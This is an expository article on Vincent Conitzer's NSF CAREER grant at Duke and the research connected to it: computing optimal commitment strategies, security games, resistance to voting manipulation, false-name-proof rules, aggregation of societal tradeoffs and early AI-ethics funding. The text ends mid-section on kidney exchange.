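# Vincent Conitzer's NSF CAREER Award at Duke University and the Research That Followed

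## What the CAREER award paid for, how much and when

Vincent Conitzer is a computer scientist who works on game theory, voting and the ethics of artificial intelligence. In 2010, when he was an assistant professor at Duke University, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave him a grant under CAREER, its program for early-career faculty. The grant, number IIS-0953756, is titled "CAREER: New Directions in Computing Game-Theoretic Solutions: Commitment and Related Topics". Conitzer's curriculum vitae (CV) lists an estimated total of $500,002, a start date of March 1, 2010 and a projected duration of 60 months, which would take the grant to the end of February 2015. Duke's list of its researchers' grants gives the same title, funder and year, but no amount.

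The sum and the length are therefore Conitzer's own estimates, and the actual end date in particular may have been later. He projected three years for a later NSF grant that began on September 1, 2015, but Duke University's *New Directions in Computational Social Choice and Mechanism Design* lists the grant's end date as August 31, 2019, a year later than he projected.

Conitzer came to Duke in 2006 from Carnegie Mellon University, where he earned his doctorate in computer science under Tuomas Sandholm. His dissertation, *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation*, was about combining the preferences of many parties into one decision, a subject he had therefore worked on well before the CAREER award. Duke appointed him in both computer science and economics. In 2011, the year after the award, it promoted him directly from assistant to full professor, and in 2015 he also became a professor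 of philosophy. After more than fifteen years at Duke, he returned to Carnegie Mellon, where he directs the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), and kept an adjunct post at Duke.

### The terms behind the title

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. *Computing Game-Theoretic Solutions for Security*, a set of lecture slides by Conitzer, Korzhyk and Letchford, uses the penalty kick in football as its example. In the simplest version, the kicker and the goalkeeper choose left or right at the same time. The goalkeeper saves the shot if they choose the same side; otherwise the kicker scores.

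A kicker who always shoots left is easy to stop. A kicker does better with a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions with set probabilities. If the kicker shoots left 70 percent of the time and right 30 percent, a goalkeeper who learns this can dive left every time and save 70 percent of the shots. An even split is the only one the goalkeeper can't exploit.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. If everybody drives on the right, for example, nobody does better by switching to the left alone. Everybody driving on the left is also an equilibrium, so a game can have more than one. The penalty kick has just one, in which both players choose each side half the time and the kicker scores on half the kicks.

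"Computing game-theoretic solutions" means designing algorithms that find such strategies in games too large to solve by hand. Conitzer explains in *Computing Game-Theoretic Solutions and Applications to Security* that researchers had adopted game theory as a framework for designing systems of many self-interested agents, but that the framework is of little use to designers without an efficient way to compute solutions.

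The word "commitment" in the award's title refers to a change in the order of play. One party, the leader, fixes a strategy first, and the other, the follower, sees it and responds. Economists call this a Stackelberg model. For example, a town commits to a mixed strategy when it lets drivers find out how often its wardens check a street, but not on which days. The computational problem is to find the best strategy for the leader to fix, and Conitzer and Sandholm had published on it before the grant began.

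Conitzer's work at Duke also involves two fields that are not named in the award's title. One is social choice, the study of how to reach a decision from the preferences of several people, for example by voting. Conitzer's *Making Decisions Based on the Preferences of Multiple Agents* gives examples ranging from sharing household chores to electing a government. Even dividing chores can be a computational problem. If four housemates have ten chores to divide, and each chore goes to one person, there are 4¹⁰ possible allocations, a little over a million, which is too many for a housemate to rank. Computational social choice is the part of the field that studies what people or machines can do efficiently in such cases.

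Mechanism design means starting from a desired outcome and finding rules that will produce it when everyone acts in their own interest. For example, a parent can have one child cut the cake and the other choose the first piece, which gives the child who cuts a selfish reason to cut evenly.

### How a CAREER grant works

Applicants for CAREER grants, unlike those for ordinary NSF project grants, submit a plan for research and also one for a career that includes teaching. Tarbox (2002), in *Amy Greenwald receives CAREER award*, quoted NSF's description of the grants as its "most prestigious awards for new faculty members" and its criterion that applicants' plans should "effectively integrate research and education". Binghamton University, reporting a more recent award to one of its engineers, described recipients as early-career faculty with the potential to be role models in both research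 and education. In fall 2009, the semester before his grant began, Conitzer's course on computational microeconomics put him in the top 5 percent of Duke's undergraduate instructors.

NSF allows applicants three attempts at a CAREER award, according to Duke University's *Alumnus Lirong Xia Wins NSF CAREER Award*. Xia, a former doctoral student of Conitzer's, won on the first attempt. The grant was for $525,000 over five years, close to Conitzer's half a million, and Xia said its direct benefit was supporting one doctoral student for the whole period. A CAREER grant in computer science can therefore support a student through a doctorate, but it does not fund a laboratory.

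NSF still makes these grants. A recent one, *Responsiveness to Heterogeneous Preferences in AI Alignment and Deployment*, went to Paul Goelz of Cornell University with an estimated total of $598,252, of which NSF had obligated (formally committed) $367,129. Such a gap is normal in a continuing grant, where NSF commits the money in installments. Conitzer's CV also labels his $500,002 an estimated total, so the amount NSF finally paid could be different.

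### Commitment, not social choice

NSF supported Conitzer's research on social choice, which includes voting, through grants separate from the CAREER award, as the list of NSF research grants he led at Duke shows. The title of his CAREER award does not mention social choice, although he wrote his dissertation on combining preferences and won the Social Choice and Welfare Prize in 2014. NSF has given other CAREER grants for the subject, including Xia's and Greenwald's 2002 grant at Brown University, which had "Computational social choice theory" in its title. The figures again come from Conitzer's CV.

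| NSF award | Subject | Start and projected length | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIS-0812113 | Social choice when the alternatives are combinations of many smaller decisions | September 2008, 48 months | $429,212 |
| IIS-0953756 (CAREER) | Computing game-theoretic solutions, above all commitment | March 2010, 60 months | $500,002 |
| CCF-1101659 | Mechanism design for highly anonymous settings | September 2011, 36 months | $400,000 |
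| IIS-1527434 | Social choice and mechanism design | September 2015, 36 months | $499,972 |
| IIS-1814056 | Designing preferences, beliefs and identities for AI | September 2018, 36 months | $400,000 |
| Total | | | $2,229,186 |

The CAREER award was the largest of the five grants, at $30 more than the 2015 grant, and makes up about 22 percent of the total. The two grants with social choice in their titles total $929,184, nearly twice the CAREER award. The table leaves out $45,000 for a mentoring event for doctoral students at a 2010 conference and a grant on datacenter hardware that a colleague led. It also leaves out money from outside NSF, such as the Future of Life Institute's grant for work on AI ethics, Conitzer's Guggenheim Fellowship and the private funding of FOCAL.

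The 2008 grant overlapped with the CAREER award for two and a half years on the projected dates. Conitzer's plan for it, published in the National Science Foundation's abstract, had five parts, all concerning decisions with far too many alternatives for anyone to rank. He would first look for a language in which voters could state their preferences compactly, then a rule for turning those statements into a decision, and then an algorithm to carry out the rule. He would also look for ways to ask voters a few simple questions instead of requiring a full report, and study whether a system could make successful manipulation by insincere voters too hard to calculate. One intended use was in teams of search-and-rescue robots from different designers, which would vote on how to divide up the exploration. Another argument for the grant was that Europe was beginning to take the lead in the field and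 the grant would help the United States keep its expertise.

This research program is different from the work on commitment, although the two overlapped. In 2010 Xia gave a talk on joint work called "Stackelberg Voting Games", in which voters vote one after another and later voters can respond to the votes already cast. Either grant could have covered this topic, and the title alone does not show which one did.

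The remaining grants belong to neither program alone. The 2011 award came from NSF's *Interface between Computer Science and Economics & Social Science (ICES)* program, announced the year before for research on the border of those fields. In "highly anonymous" settings, which are common on the internet, one person can easily take part under several names. The 2018 award differed most from the others, and by then commitment was no longer the main subject of Conitzer's NSF funding. Most research on AI agents takes as given an agent's goals, its beliefs, and the boundary between one agent and the next. According to the grant's NSF abstract, the designers of real systems have to choose all of these, and the project would study that choice with tools from decision theory, game theory, social choice and mechanism design.

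### The presidential award and the Army's money

Conitzer also received the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers (PECASE), which is easy to confuse with the CAREER award. The PECASE was for 2011, and the White House announced it in 2012. Duke University's profile page, *Vincent Conitzer*, lists the two as separate honors. The PECASE came with its own grant, number W911NF-12-1-0550, from the US Army Research Office. Conitzer's CV lists it at an estimated $1,000,000 over five years, twice the CAREER amount.

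The Army grant's subject, however, was close to that of the CAREER award. Duke University's *Computing Game-Theoretic Solutions for Security in the Medium Term* (2018), the final report on the grant, covers September 14, 2012 to September 13, 2017. The grant's stated aim was to extend algorithms already used for airport security, federal air marshals and Coast Guard patrols to new settings and to situations that unfold over several periods.

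Several of the results concern commitment. In one paper Conitzer asked what happens when a leader can commit only in part. A defender earns a reputation for a mixed strategy because attackers watch what the defender does, but they cannot see some actions even afterwards, so the defender can shift probability among those undetected. With Yuqian Li, a doctoral student, he studied tests such as the driver's license exam, whose questions tend to leak. The examiner commits to probabilities for drawing each question, and the candidate, who can memorize only so many answers, decides which ones to learn. The same calculation applies to an inspector who can visit only a few of many suspected nuclear sites. With Yuan Deng, also a doctoral student, he studied "disarmament games", in which players take turns giving up some of their own options. One player's concession can make it worthwhile for the other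 to concede too, but the sequence needs careful planning, because at each step a player may be tempted to stop and take advantage of what the other has already given up.

The Army also funded this kind of research outside the PECASE grant. In September 2009, six months before the CAREER award began, the Army Research Office gave Conitzer and a Duke colleague, Parr, $240,000 for algorithms to compute Stackelberg strategies in large, realistic games. From August 2011, Conitzer also took part in a multi-university Army project on game theory and human adversaries, led by Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California, whose group built many of the security applications. Conitzer's part was projected at $571,625 over five years. Together with the PECASE grant, these sums total $1,811,625, more than three and a half times the CAREER award.

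Conitzer's grants overlapped, so it is hard to trace individual results to the NSF grant. Two of his doctoral students, Dmytro Korzhyk and Joshua Letchford, defended dissertations on security games and Stackelberg games in April 2013, in the fourth year of the CAREER award. By then the multi-university project and the PECASE grant were also running. The dates and the subject make it plausible that the CAREER award supported the two students, but they fit the Army grants equally well. The funding acknowledgments in the papers would be better evidence.

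## Computing the best strategy to commit to

Conitzer and his students explained commitment, the subject of the CAREER award, with a game that has four outcomes. The leader chooses Up or Down, and the follower chooses Left or Right. Each cell of the table gives the leader's payoff first, then the follower's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the two players choose at the same time, the leader should play Up, which earns one point more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out and so plays Left, the better reply to Up. Up and Left is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives the leader 1 point.

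If the leader commits to Down first, a follower who sees this will choose Right, which gives the follower 1 instead of 0, and the leader gets 2. Down is still the leader's worse action in either column, but committing to it leads the follower to choose the column where the leader earns more.

The leader can do even better by committing to a mixed strategy. If the leader commits to playing Down 51 percent of the time and Up 49 percent, the follower still gets slightly more from Right than from Left (0.51 against 0.49), and the leader averages 2.49. The leader's payoff rises as the mix approaches half and half, where the follower is indifferent between the columns. If the follower then picks Right, the leader gets 2.5, the most the leader can get by committing in this game.

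Researchers assume that the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favor. Without that assumption, the leader would have no best strategy, because there would always be a slightly better one. A real leader would want some margin, because if the leader played Down exactly half the time, a follower who chose Left would cut the leader's payoff to 0.5. Playing Down 55 percent of the time gives the follower a clear reason to choose Right and lowers the leader's payoff by only 0.05.

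### One linear program for each response

In 2006, four years before the award, Conitzer and Sandholm published a general method for two-player games in *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*. The method uses linear programs, which are problems of maximizing a weighted sum while keeping other weighted sums within limits. Computers can solve these in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

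The leader's best strategy is difficult to compute because it depends on how the follower will respond, and that response depends on the strategy. Conitzer and Sandholm avoided this circularity by fixing the follower's response first. Korzhyk's Duke dissertation, *Security Games* (2013), sets out the method as follows.

1. Take one of the follower's actions and call it b.
2. Among all the mixed strategies to which b is a best response, find the one that pays the leader most. Write p(a) for the probability that the leader plays action a, and u₁ and u₂ for the payoffs of leader and follower. The linear program is:
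   - maximize Σ p(a) · u₁(a, b), the leader's expected payoff,
   - subject to Σ p(a) · u₂(a, b) ≥ Σ p(a) · u₂(a, b′) for every other follower action b′,
   - with Σ p(a) = 1 and p(a) ≥ 0 for every a.
3. Do the same for each of the follower's other actions. If no strategy makes an action a best response, its program has no solution and drops out.
4. Compare the solutions and commit to the one that pays the leader most.

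The example needs two programs. Let p be the probability of Up. For Left, the leader's payoff is p, and the follower prefers Left only if p ≥ 1 − p. The best choice is p = 1, which gives the leader 1. For Right, the leader's payoff is 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, and the constraint is 1 − p ≥ p, so p can't exceed one half. The leader therefore does best by committing to p = 1/2, which gives 2.5.

By contrast, nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding even one Nash equilibrium in a two-player game, a problem that is PPAD-complete. Finding the best equilibrium is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also solve many other problems for which nobody has found one. Commitment also removes the question of which equilibrium to play, because the follower only has to respond to the leader's announced strategy.

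Conitzer and Sandholm also showed that computing the best mixed strategy to commit to is NP-hard with three players. It is NP-hard with two players as well if the follower may be of several types with different payoffs and the leader doesn't know which type it faces. Each type may respond differently, so their method would have to solve a linear program for every combination of responses. Ten types with five actions each give 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly ten million. Approximating the optimum doesn't help much. Letchford (2013), *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games*, the other Duke dissertation on the subject, shows that unless P = NP, the best share of the optimum that a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee shrinks as the number of types grows. Letchford, Conitzer and their colleague Munagala had published on this in 2009, so this work too predates the award.

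With three players, it isn't obvious what commitment should mean. The two followers could play a Nash equilibrium, or all three players could commit in turn. In 2011, Conitzer and Korzhyk proposed a third model, in which the leader commits to a correlated strategy that assigns a probability to each combination of all players' actions. The leader draws a combination and tells each follower only that follower's part, and the probabilities must make it worthwhile for each follower to obey. Korzhyk shows that this gives the same result as ordinary commitment when there are two players, and that a single linear program finds the best correlated strategy in polynomial time for two or more players.

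### Guards, targets and schedules

Most of the Duke work in the grant years concerned security, because others had begun to use these algorithms in that field. Tambe's group at the University of Southern California built ARMOR, which has scheduled vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport since 2007. The group's IRIS system has assigned federal air marshals to flights since 2009. The CAREER award came too late to have funded either system. PROTECT, which schedules Coast Guard patrols in the port of Boston, followed in 2011, during the award's term, but it also came from the California group. In 2013 Letchford listed two more systems as still under evaluation, GUARDS for airport security nationwide and TRUSTS for catching passengers without tickets on the Los Angeles subway.

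All of these systems treat the defender as a leader who commits to a random schedule. In a security game, the attacker picks one target and the defender has a limited number of guards, dogs or other resources. Each side has two payoffs for each target, one if it is covered and one if it is not. Covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but the payoffs need not be exact opposites. For example, an attacker may also care about a target's propaganda value or the cost of attacking it.

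The 2006 method needs a variable for every possible allocation of guards, which makes it impractical for large games. Ten identical guards and a hundred targets give about 17 trillion allocations. In 2009, Kiekintveld, Tambe and colleagues described a compact way to represent such games, but left open how hard they are to solve. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr answered that question for the main variants in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games* (2010).

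Their shortcut is to compute only how often each guard should be at each target, which takes at most a thousand variables in the example above. The defender must then turn these frequencies into a roster. Suppose guard A should spend half the days at gate 1 and half at gate 2, and guard B half at gate 2 and half at gate 3. If each guard tossed a separate coin, both would be at gate 2 on a quarter of the days and neither on another quarter. The defender should instead choose at random each day between two rosters, A at gate 1 with B at gate 2, or A at gate 2 with B at gate 3, so that gate 2 always has a guard. By a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann, such a set of rosters exists whenever each guard covers one target at a time, and a known algorithm finds it in polynomial time.

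The guarantee can fail when a guard covers several targets on one schedule, as an air marshal does by flying out on one flight and back on another. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with two marshals and four flights. Each marshal has a choice of two round trips, and the four trips are all different. In the linear program's solution, each marshal flies each available trip half the time, and every flight has a marshal with probability 1. But any trip by the first marshal shares a flight with any trip by the second, so together they can cover at most three flights.

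Whether another fast method exists depends on the schedules and on whether the guards are interchangeable:

| Targets on one schedule | Interchangeable guards | Guards with different possible schedules |
|---|---|---|
| One | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Two, always one outbound and one return flight | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Any two | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Three or more | NP-hard | NP-hard |

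The proof for schedules of three targets uses the old puzzle of deciding whether you can choose triples from a given collection so that every item appears exactly once. Each item becomes a target, each triple becomes a schedule, and the defender gets one guard for every three targets. The defender can protect everything with certainty only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast algorithm for the security game would also solve the puzzle, which is NP-hard. Airport checkpoints fall in the easy first row, but air marshals can fall in a hard one if different marshals can fly different trips. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and the paper left open whether algorithms could solve typical instances quickly.

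### Attackers who may not be watching

The approach assumes that the attacker learns the defender's probabilities and chooses the best response to them. Conitzer gives the usual argument that the attacker can learn these probabilities. The defender has to act every day, but the attacker can wait, and can drive to a terminal many times with nothing suspicious in the car to see how often there is a checkpoint. He concedes that it is debatable whether this holds in every application. Undercover officers, for instance, are hard to observe.

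Often, though, the defender should do the same thing whether or not the attacker can observe the commitment. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011), which Conitzer and Tambe co-wrote, considers the defender's Nash equilibrium strategies, which suit an attacker who can't observe. It proves that every best commitment is also a Nash strategy if the defender may always leave out part of a schedule. Suppose that a commitment left the attacker with a higher payoff than necessary. The defender could then shift some coverage onto all of the attacker's favorite targets while keeping them the favorites. More coverage where the attack will come is better for the defender, so the original commitment wasn't the best one. The best commitment must therefore hold the attacker's payoff to the minimum, and in these games the strategies that do so are exactly the defender's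 Nash strategies.

Airport security meets the condition, because each checkpoint or dog team covers one place. Air marshals don't, because they have to complete their round trips. In principle a marshal could fly one leg as an ordinary passenger, but few attackers would believe that the marshal would not respond to a hijacking. To study such cases, Korzhyk and colleagues generated random games with ten targets, a thousand for each combination of settings. In fewer than 6 percent of the games with a single attack, the best commitment was not a Nash strategy, and that share fell to zero as the number of possible schedules grew.

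With two or more simultaneous attacks, the two strategies often differed, and the defender then needs to know whether the attacker can see the schedule. In one of the paper's examples, a defender has one guard and an attacker can strike two of three targets. The defender loses 11 points if the first target is attacked without a guard and 10 if it is attacked with one. For each of the other two, the defender loses 3 points without a guard and nothing with one. If the attacker can see the schedule, the defender should guard the first target two-thirds of the time, which is just enough to steer both attacks to the other targets, and loses 5 points on average. If the attacker can't see it, guarding the first target doesn't deter the attacker and saves only one point. In equilibrium, the defender therefore leaves that target unguarded, the attacker always hits it, and the defender loses 12.5 points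 on average.

The same paper proposes modeling this uncertainty as a fixed probability that the attacker sees the defender's strategy. If the best commitment is also a Nash strategy, it remains an equilibrium strategy at any probability. Otherwise, the right strategy may be neither the best commitment nor a Nash strategy, and *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability*, by Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, addresses how to compute it. Economists had debated a related issue since 1995, when Kyle Bagwell questioned whether committing to a single action has any value if the follower sees it imperfectly. Later work found that a leader who commits to a mixed strategy keeps the advantage.

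The other half of the assumption, that attackers respond optimally, has less theoretical support. PROTECT drops it and uses a quantal response model, in which the attacker is more likely to choose better options but sometimes errs. Tambe's group also tested strategies on human players who had only limited observations of the defender, and the strategy that performed best allowed for a known human bias in estimating probabilities. These changes alter the model of the attacker but keep the commitment framework.

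In a Nash equilibrium, the alternative to commitment, the attacker can't see the defender's strategy and has to know the defender's payoffs to predict it. Korzhyk and colleagues consider this assumption much harder to justify. An attacker who watches the defender needs to know only the schedule. Under commitment, though, the defender must estimate the attacker's payoffs, and allowing for several possible sets of payoffs brings back the NP-hard problem of unknown types.

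### How much commitment is worth

In *On the value of commitment*, Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer (2014) measured the advantage of commitment as the ratio of the leader's payoff with commitment to the payoff without it. In the game at the start of this section, the ratio is 2/1 = 2 for committing to a single action and 2.5/1 = 2.5 for committing to a mixed strategy. Committing to a mixed strategy therefore gives the leader 2.5/2 = 1.25 times the payoff of committing to a single action.

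In other games these ratios have no upper limit, even when each player has only two actions. Letchford's dissertation, which contains the proofs, shows that this is also true of simple security games. One of his examples shows how this is consistent with the finding that the best commitment in such games is usually a Nash strategy anyway. The defender has one guard and two targets, A and B. If the attacker strikes A, the defender gets 0.01 with the guard there and 0 without. If the attacker strikes B, the defender gets 1 with the guard there and 0.5 without. The attacker gets 1 for hitting an unguarded target and 0 otherwise.

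In the Nash equilibrium, the defender guards each target half the time, the attacker strikes A about 98 percent of the time, and the defender's average payoff is about 0.02. A defender who can commit guards A very slightly more than half the time. An attacker who sees this always strikes B, which raises the defender's average payoff to about 0.75. Nearly the whole gain comes from the attacker's response, since the defender's strategy has hardly changed. So a defender can safely use the commitment strategy against an attacker who isn't watching, but can't count on the same payoff.

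In traffic games, the benefit of commitment has a finite limit. If n drivers choose routes and the cost of each road rises in proportion to the number of drivers on it, commitment can cut the leader's cost by a factor of up to n. The largest reduction occurs when all the other drivers would otherwise share the leader's route and the commitment leads them all to choose other routes. If costs rise with the square of the traffic, the limit is n², or nine for three drivers. All these figures are extremes from games constructed to produce them. The 2014 paper also reports averages over randomly drawn games.

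### Which work names the grant

The acknowledgments are better evidence than the dates of what the CAREER award supported. The papers on complexity, on Nash strategies and on the value of commitment all acknowledge the award, grant IIS-0953756. Conitzer's 2012 overview of the field and both dissertations do too, which documents the award's support for the two students. All six works also acknowledge other funding.

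| Work | Other NSF grants | Army Research Office | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korzhyk and colleagues, 2010 | Social choice (2008) | Yes | Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), Sloan fellowship |
| Korzhyk and colleagues, 2011 | Social choice (2008) | Yes | Department of Homeland Security, Sloan fellowship |
| Conitzer, 2012 | Social choice (2008), mechanism design (2011) | Yes | Sloan fellowship |
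| Korzhyk, 2013 | Social choice (2008) | Yes | DARPA, Duke fellowship |
| Letchford, 2013 | Social choice (2008), mechanism design (2011) | Yes | Sloan fellowship |
| Letchford and colleagues, 2014 | Social choice (2008), mechanism design (2011) | Yes, including the PECASE grant | Sloan fellowship |

All six also acknowledge the 2008 grant for social choice, although none is mainly about voting. An acknowledgment is therefore good evidence that a grant supported the people who did the work, but weaker evidence that it paid for a particular result. The 2011 paper makes this distinction, crediting Homeland Security with supporting the research and the NSF and Army grants with supporting Korzhyk and Conitzer.

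The dates also weaken the link between the award and the earliest results. The complexity paper came out in July 2010, four months after the grant's start date, and the first version of the paper on Nash strategies appeared at a conference that year. Much of the work on both was probably under way before the CAREER money arrived. The dissertations and the 2014 paper are easier to attribute to the award, since the students did much of that work while it was running.

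## From voting rules to the ethics of AI

Alongside the work on commitment, Conitzer and his students studied voting, including insincere voting. Conitzer and Walsh give a small example in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*. Three voters choose among a, b and c. The option with the most votes wins, and ties go to the option that comes first in the alphabet. The first voter votes for a and the second for b. The third likes c best, then b, then a. If the third voter sincerely votes for c, all three options tie and a wins. If the third voter votes for b instead, b wins, which that voter prefers to a.

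Under any reasonable voting rule, a voter can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that with three or more options and no restrictions on voters' preferences, every rule that picks a single winner without using chance has at least one of three defects: one fixed voter always decides, some option can never win, or a voter can sometimes gain by lying. When voters do lie, well-informed voters have more influence than others, and a popular option can lose merely because everybody expects it to.

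### Making insincere voting hard to compute

In 1989 Bartholdi and colleagues suggested defending against lying voters by choosing a rule under which a useful lie may exist but is too hard to find. Under many rules, finding one is easy. The voter ranks the desired winner first, then fills each lower place with any option that can go there without overtaking that winner. But finding a useful lie is NP-hard under the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes to the voters' next choices. Under the Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, one voter can find the best lie quickly, but the problem is NP-hard for two voters working together.

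Under the veto rule, each voter votes against one option, and the option with the fewest votes against it wins. Suppose votes have weights, as at a shareholders' meeting, and the votes cast so far put a total weight of 11 against option a and none against options b and c. Five allies who want a to win hold weights of 6, 6, 4, 4 and 4. They succeed only if they put both sixes against one rival and all three fours against the other, so that b and c each have 12 against them. Any other split leaves b or c with at most 10, and a loses. Five weights are easy to divide by trial and error, but deciding whether a long list of large numbers splits evenly is NP-hard.

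Conitzer's own results are among the reasons not to rely on computational difficulty as a defense against strategic voting. An algorithm that he and colleagues published in 2007 often quickly finds effective lies under the single transferable vote, even with hundreds of options, although the problem is NP-hard. He and Xia also showed, for a very large class of voting rules and under some assumptions about how votes vary, that the size of a group of strategic voters usually determines whether it can change the result. If the group grows more slowly than the square root of the number of voters, its chance of being able to do so falls toward zero. If it grows faster, the chance approaches certainty, which leaves few cases where computational difficulty could protect an election.

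### Voting under several names

On the internet, voters can also cheat by opening several accounts. If one person prefers A and two prefer B, the first can add two false identities and win a majority vote by three to two. A false-name-proof rule removes any reason to do this. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) explains that the best such rule for two options, when extra identities are free, is the unanimity rule. If all votes go to one option, it wins; otherwise a coin flip decides. Even if 100 people prefer A and one prefers B, A wins only half the time.

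No fair rule can do better. Suppose A and B have one vote each. If a second vote for A improved A's chances, A's supporter would cast it under a false name, so the rule can't let it help. The rule can't let it hurt either, or a real second supporter would stay at home. The same holds for every further vote, so A's chance at 100 to 1 must equal its chance at 1 to 1, which is one half if the rule treats the options alike. With three or more options, the best rule responds even less to the votes, because it first picks two options at random and then applies the unanimity rule to those two.

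The result changes if an extra identity costs something, even just the effort of opening another e-mail account. Wagman and Conitzer, in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, worked out the best rule for two options in 2008. A voter gains 1 if the preferred option wins, and each extra vote costs c. When both options have votes, the rule gives the leader a winning chance of one half plus c for every vote of its lead, up to certainty. With c = 0.15, the chances are:

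| Lead in votes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's chance of winning | 50% | 65% | 80% | 95% | 100% |

An extra vote never adds more than 0.15 to a voter's expected gain, so it is never worth its cost. In a large electorate, a lead of three votes or fewer is rare, and the rule almost always picks the majority's choice.

Cooperation between voters undoes much of this. When the alternatives are tied at two votes each, A's two supporters can agree to cast one extra vote apiece. That raises A's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent, so each supporter gains 0.30 at a cost of 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer also found the best rule that withstands such deals, but it responds much less to the votes. If c = 0.1 and each voter has between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of preferring A, the rule picks the minority's choice at least 40 percent of the time in very large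 electorates.

Checking some identities is often more practical. If A leads B by 100 votes to 60, the organizer can ask 61 of A's voters to prove who they are and discard the votes of any who don't respond, repeating the check if necessary. The winner then has more verified voters than the loser has votes, so no one gains by voting under false names.

The 2008 paper predates the CAREER award, but the article with Yokoo and the chapter with Walsh both acknowledge the award. It therefore also supported some of Conitzer's work on voting.

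### Putting a number on social tradeoffs

In April 2015 Conitzer won a $50,000 Guggenheim Fellowship to work on a voting problem in which the votes are numbers. Duke University's *Conitzer Awarded $50,000 Guggenheim Fellowship* (2015) gives the typical question: how many bags of trash are as bad for the environment as using a gallon of gasoline? An agreed answer could help a government set taxes or a driver decide when to replace an old car. Measurement can settle some comparisons, such as those between activities whose only harm is carbon dioxide. In *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs*, Conitzer, Brill and Freeman (2015) doubt that most other comparisons have an objective answer and propose asking people to vote.

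For a single comparison, the median is a good choice, because one extreme vote can't move it far and nobody gains by exaggerating. With three activities it can fail. Suppose three people judge how many units of B are as bad as one unit of A, and so on:

| | B per A | C per B | C per A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Person 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Person 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 3 |

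For each person, the first number times the second equals the third. This doesn't hold for the medians, because 2 times 2 is 4 and the third median is 3. A policymaker using the medians would get one answer by comparing A with C directly and another by comparing each with B.

Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs*, repair this by choosing the consistent set of numbers closest to the votes. The simplest version measures closeness by adding up the absolute differences between the set and each person's answers. For the set (2, 1.5, 3), the differences from the three people's answers total 2 in the first column, 2.5 in the second and 4 in the third, or 8.5 in all. The set (1.5, 2, 3) also totals 8.5, the lowest total of any consistent set. The set (2, 2, 4) totals 9.

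This version's result depends on the units, even though the units of A shouldn't affect a comparison between B and C. If people measure A in batches of a hundred, the numbers in the first and third columns become a hundred times larger, so disagreement there outweighs disagreement in the second column, and the rule gives 1.5 units of C per B. If people instead measure A in hundredths of a unit, the rule gives 2.

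The authors therefore recommend measuring differences between logarithms, which makes the step from 1 to 2 as large as the step from 100 to 200. Changing units then has no effect. In the example, the medians are inconsistent by a factor of 4/3, which the rule can correct by lowering the first number, lowering the second, raising the third, or doing a little of each. It rates all these options equally, so (1.5, 2, 3), (2, 1.5, 3) and (2, 2, 4) tie, and somebody still has to choose among them.

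The paper proves that this is the only rule of its type that picks the median for two activities and whose measure of disagreement never depends on the units. The result is also easy to compute with a linear program, as in the work on commitment, because when two numbers must multiply to a third, their logarithms must add up to the third's logarithm.

Whoever chooses the questions can also change the result, by deciding whether voters rate gasoline as a whole or each of its harms separately. Suppose everyone agrees that a gallon of gasoline adds one unit of global warming and one of energy dependence. Three voters rate these two harms, in units of trash, at 2 and 1, 1 and 2, and 1 and 1. The median for each harm is 1, which makes a gallon as bad as 2 units of trash. But the voters' own totals for a gallon are 3, 3 and 2, with a median of 3.

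Both papers acknowledge the CAREER award, and the 2016 paper also names the Guggenheim Fellowship. They are the clearest documented link between the award and Conitzer's later work on ethics.

### From tradeoffs to moral judgments

On July 1, 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, announced about $7 million in grants to 37 teams (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Conitzer's team was to receive $200,000 for "How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence". The team planned systems that would judge actions by rights, promises, family roles and intentions as well as consequences. The Future of Life Institute's *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence* lists social choice theory among the tools for weighing these factors.

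The team collected people's moral judgments and used machine learning to look for patterns in them. Kumar (2016) reported in *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer* that by September 2016, the team's best program predicted people's ratings of how wrong an act was, on a five-point scale, 55 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. But people disagree, so a system that learns from them also needs a way to combine their judgments. In a 2017 talk at the AMMCS conference, Conitzer called this a problem in computational social choice and presented the tradeoffs work as an example.

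### Who gets a kidney

The team tried the whole process on kidney exchanges, which help patients who have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. These patients can swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Often several sets tie. For example, a patient with blood type A and a type B donor can swap with either of two type B patients who have type A donors, but not with both.

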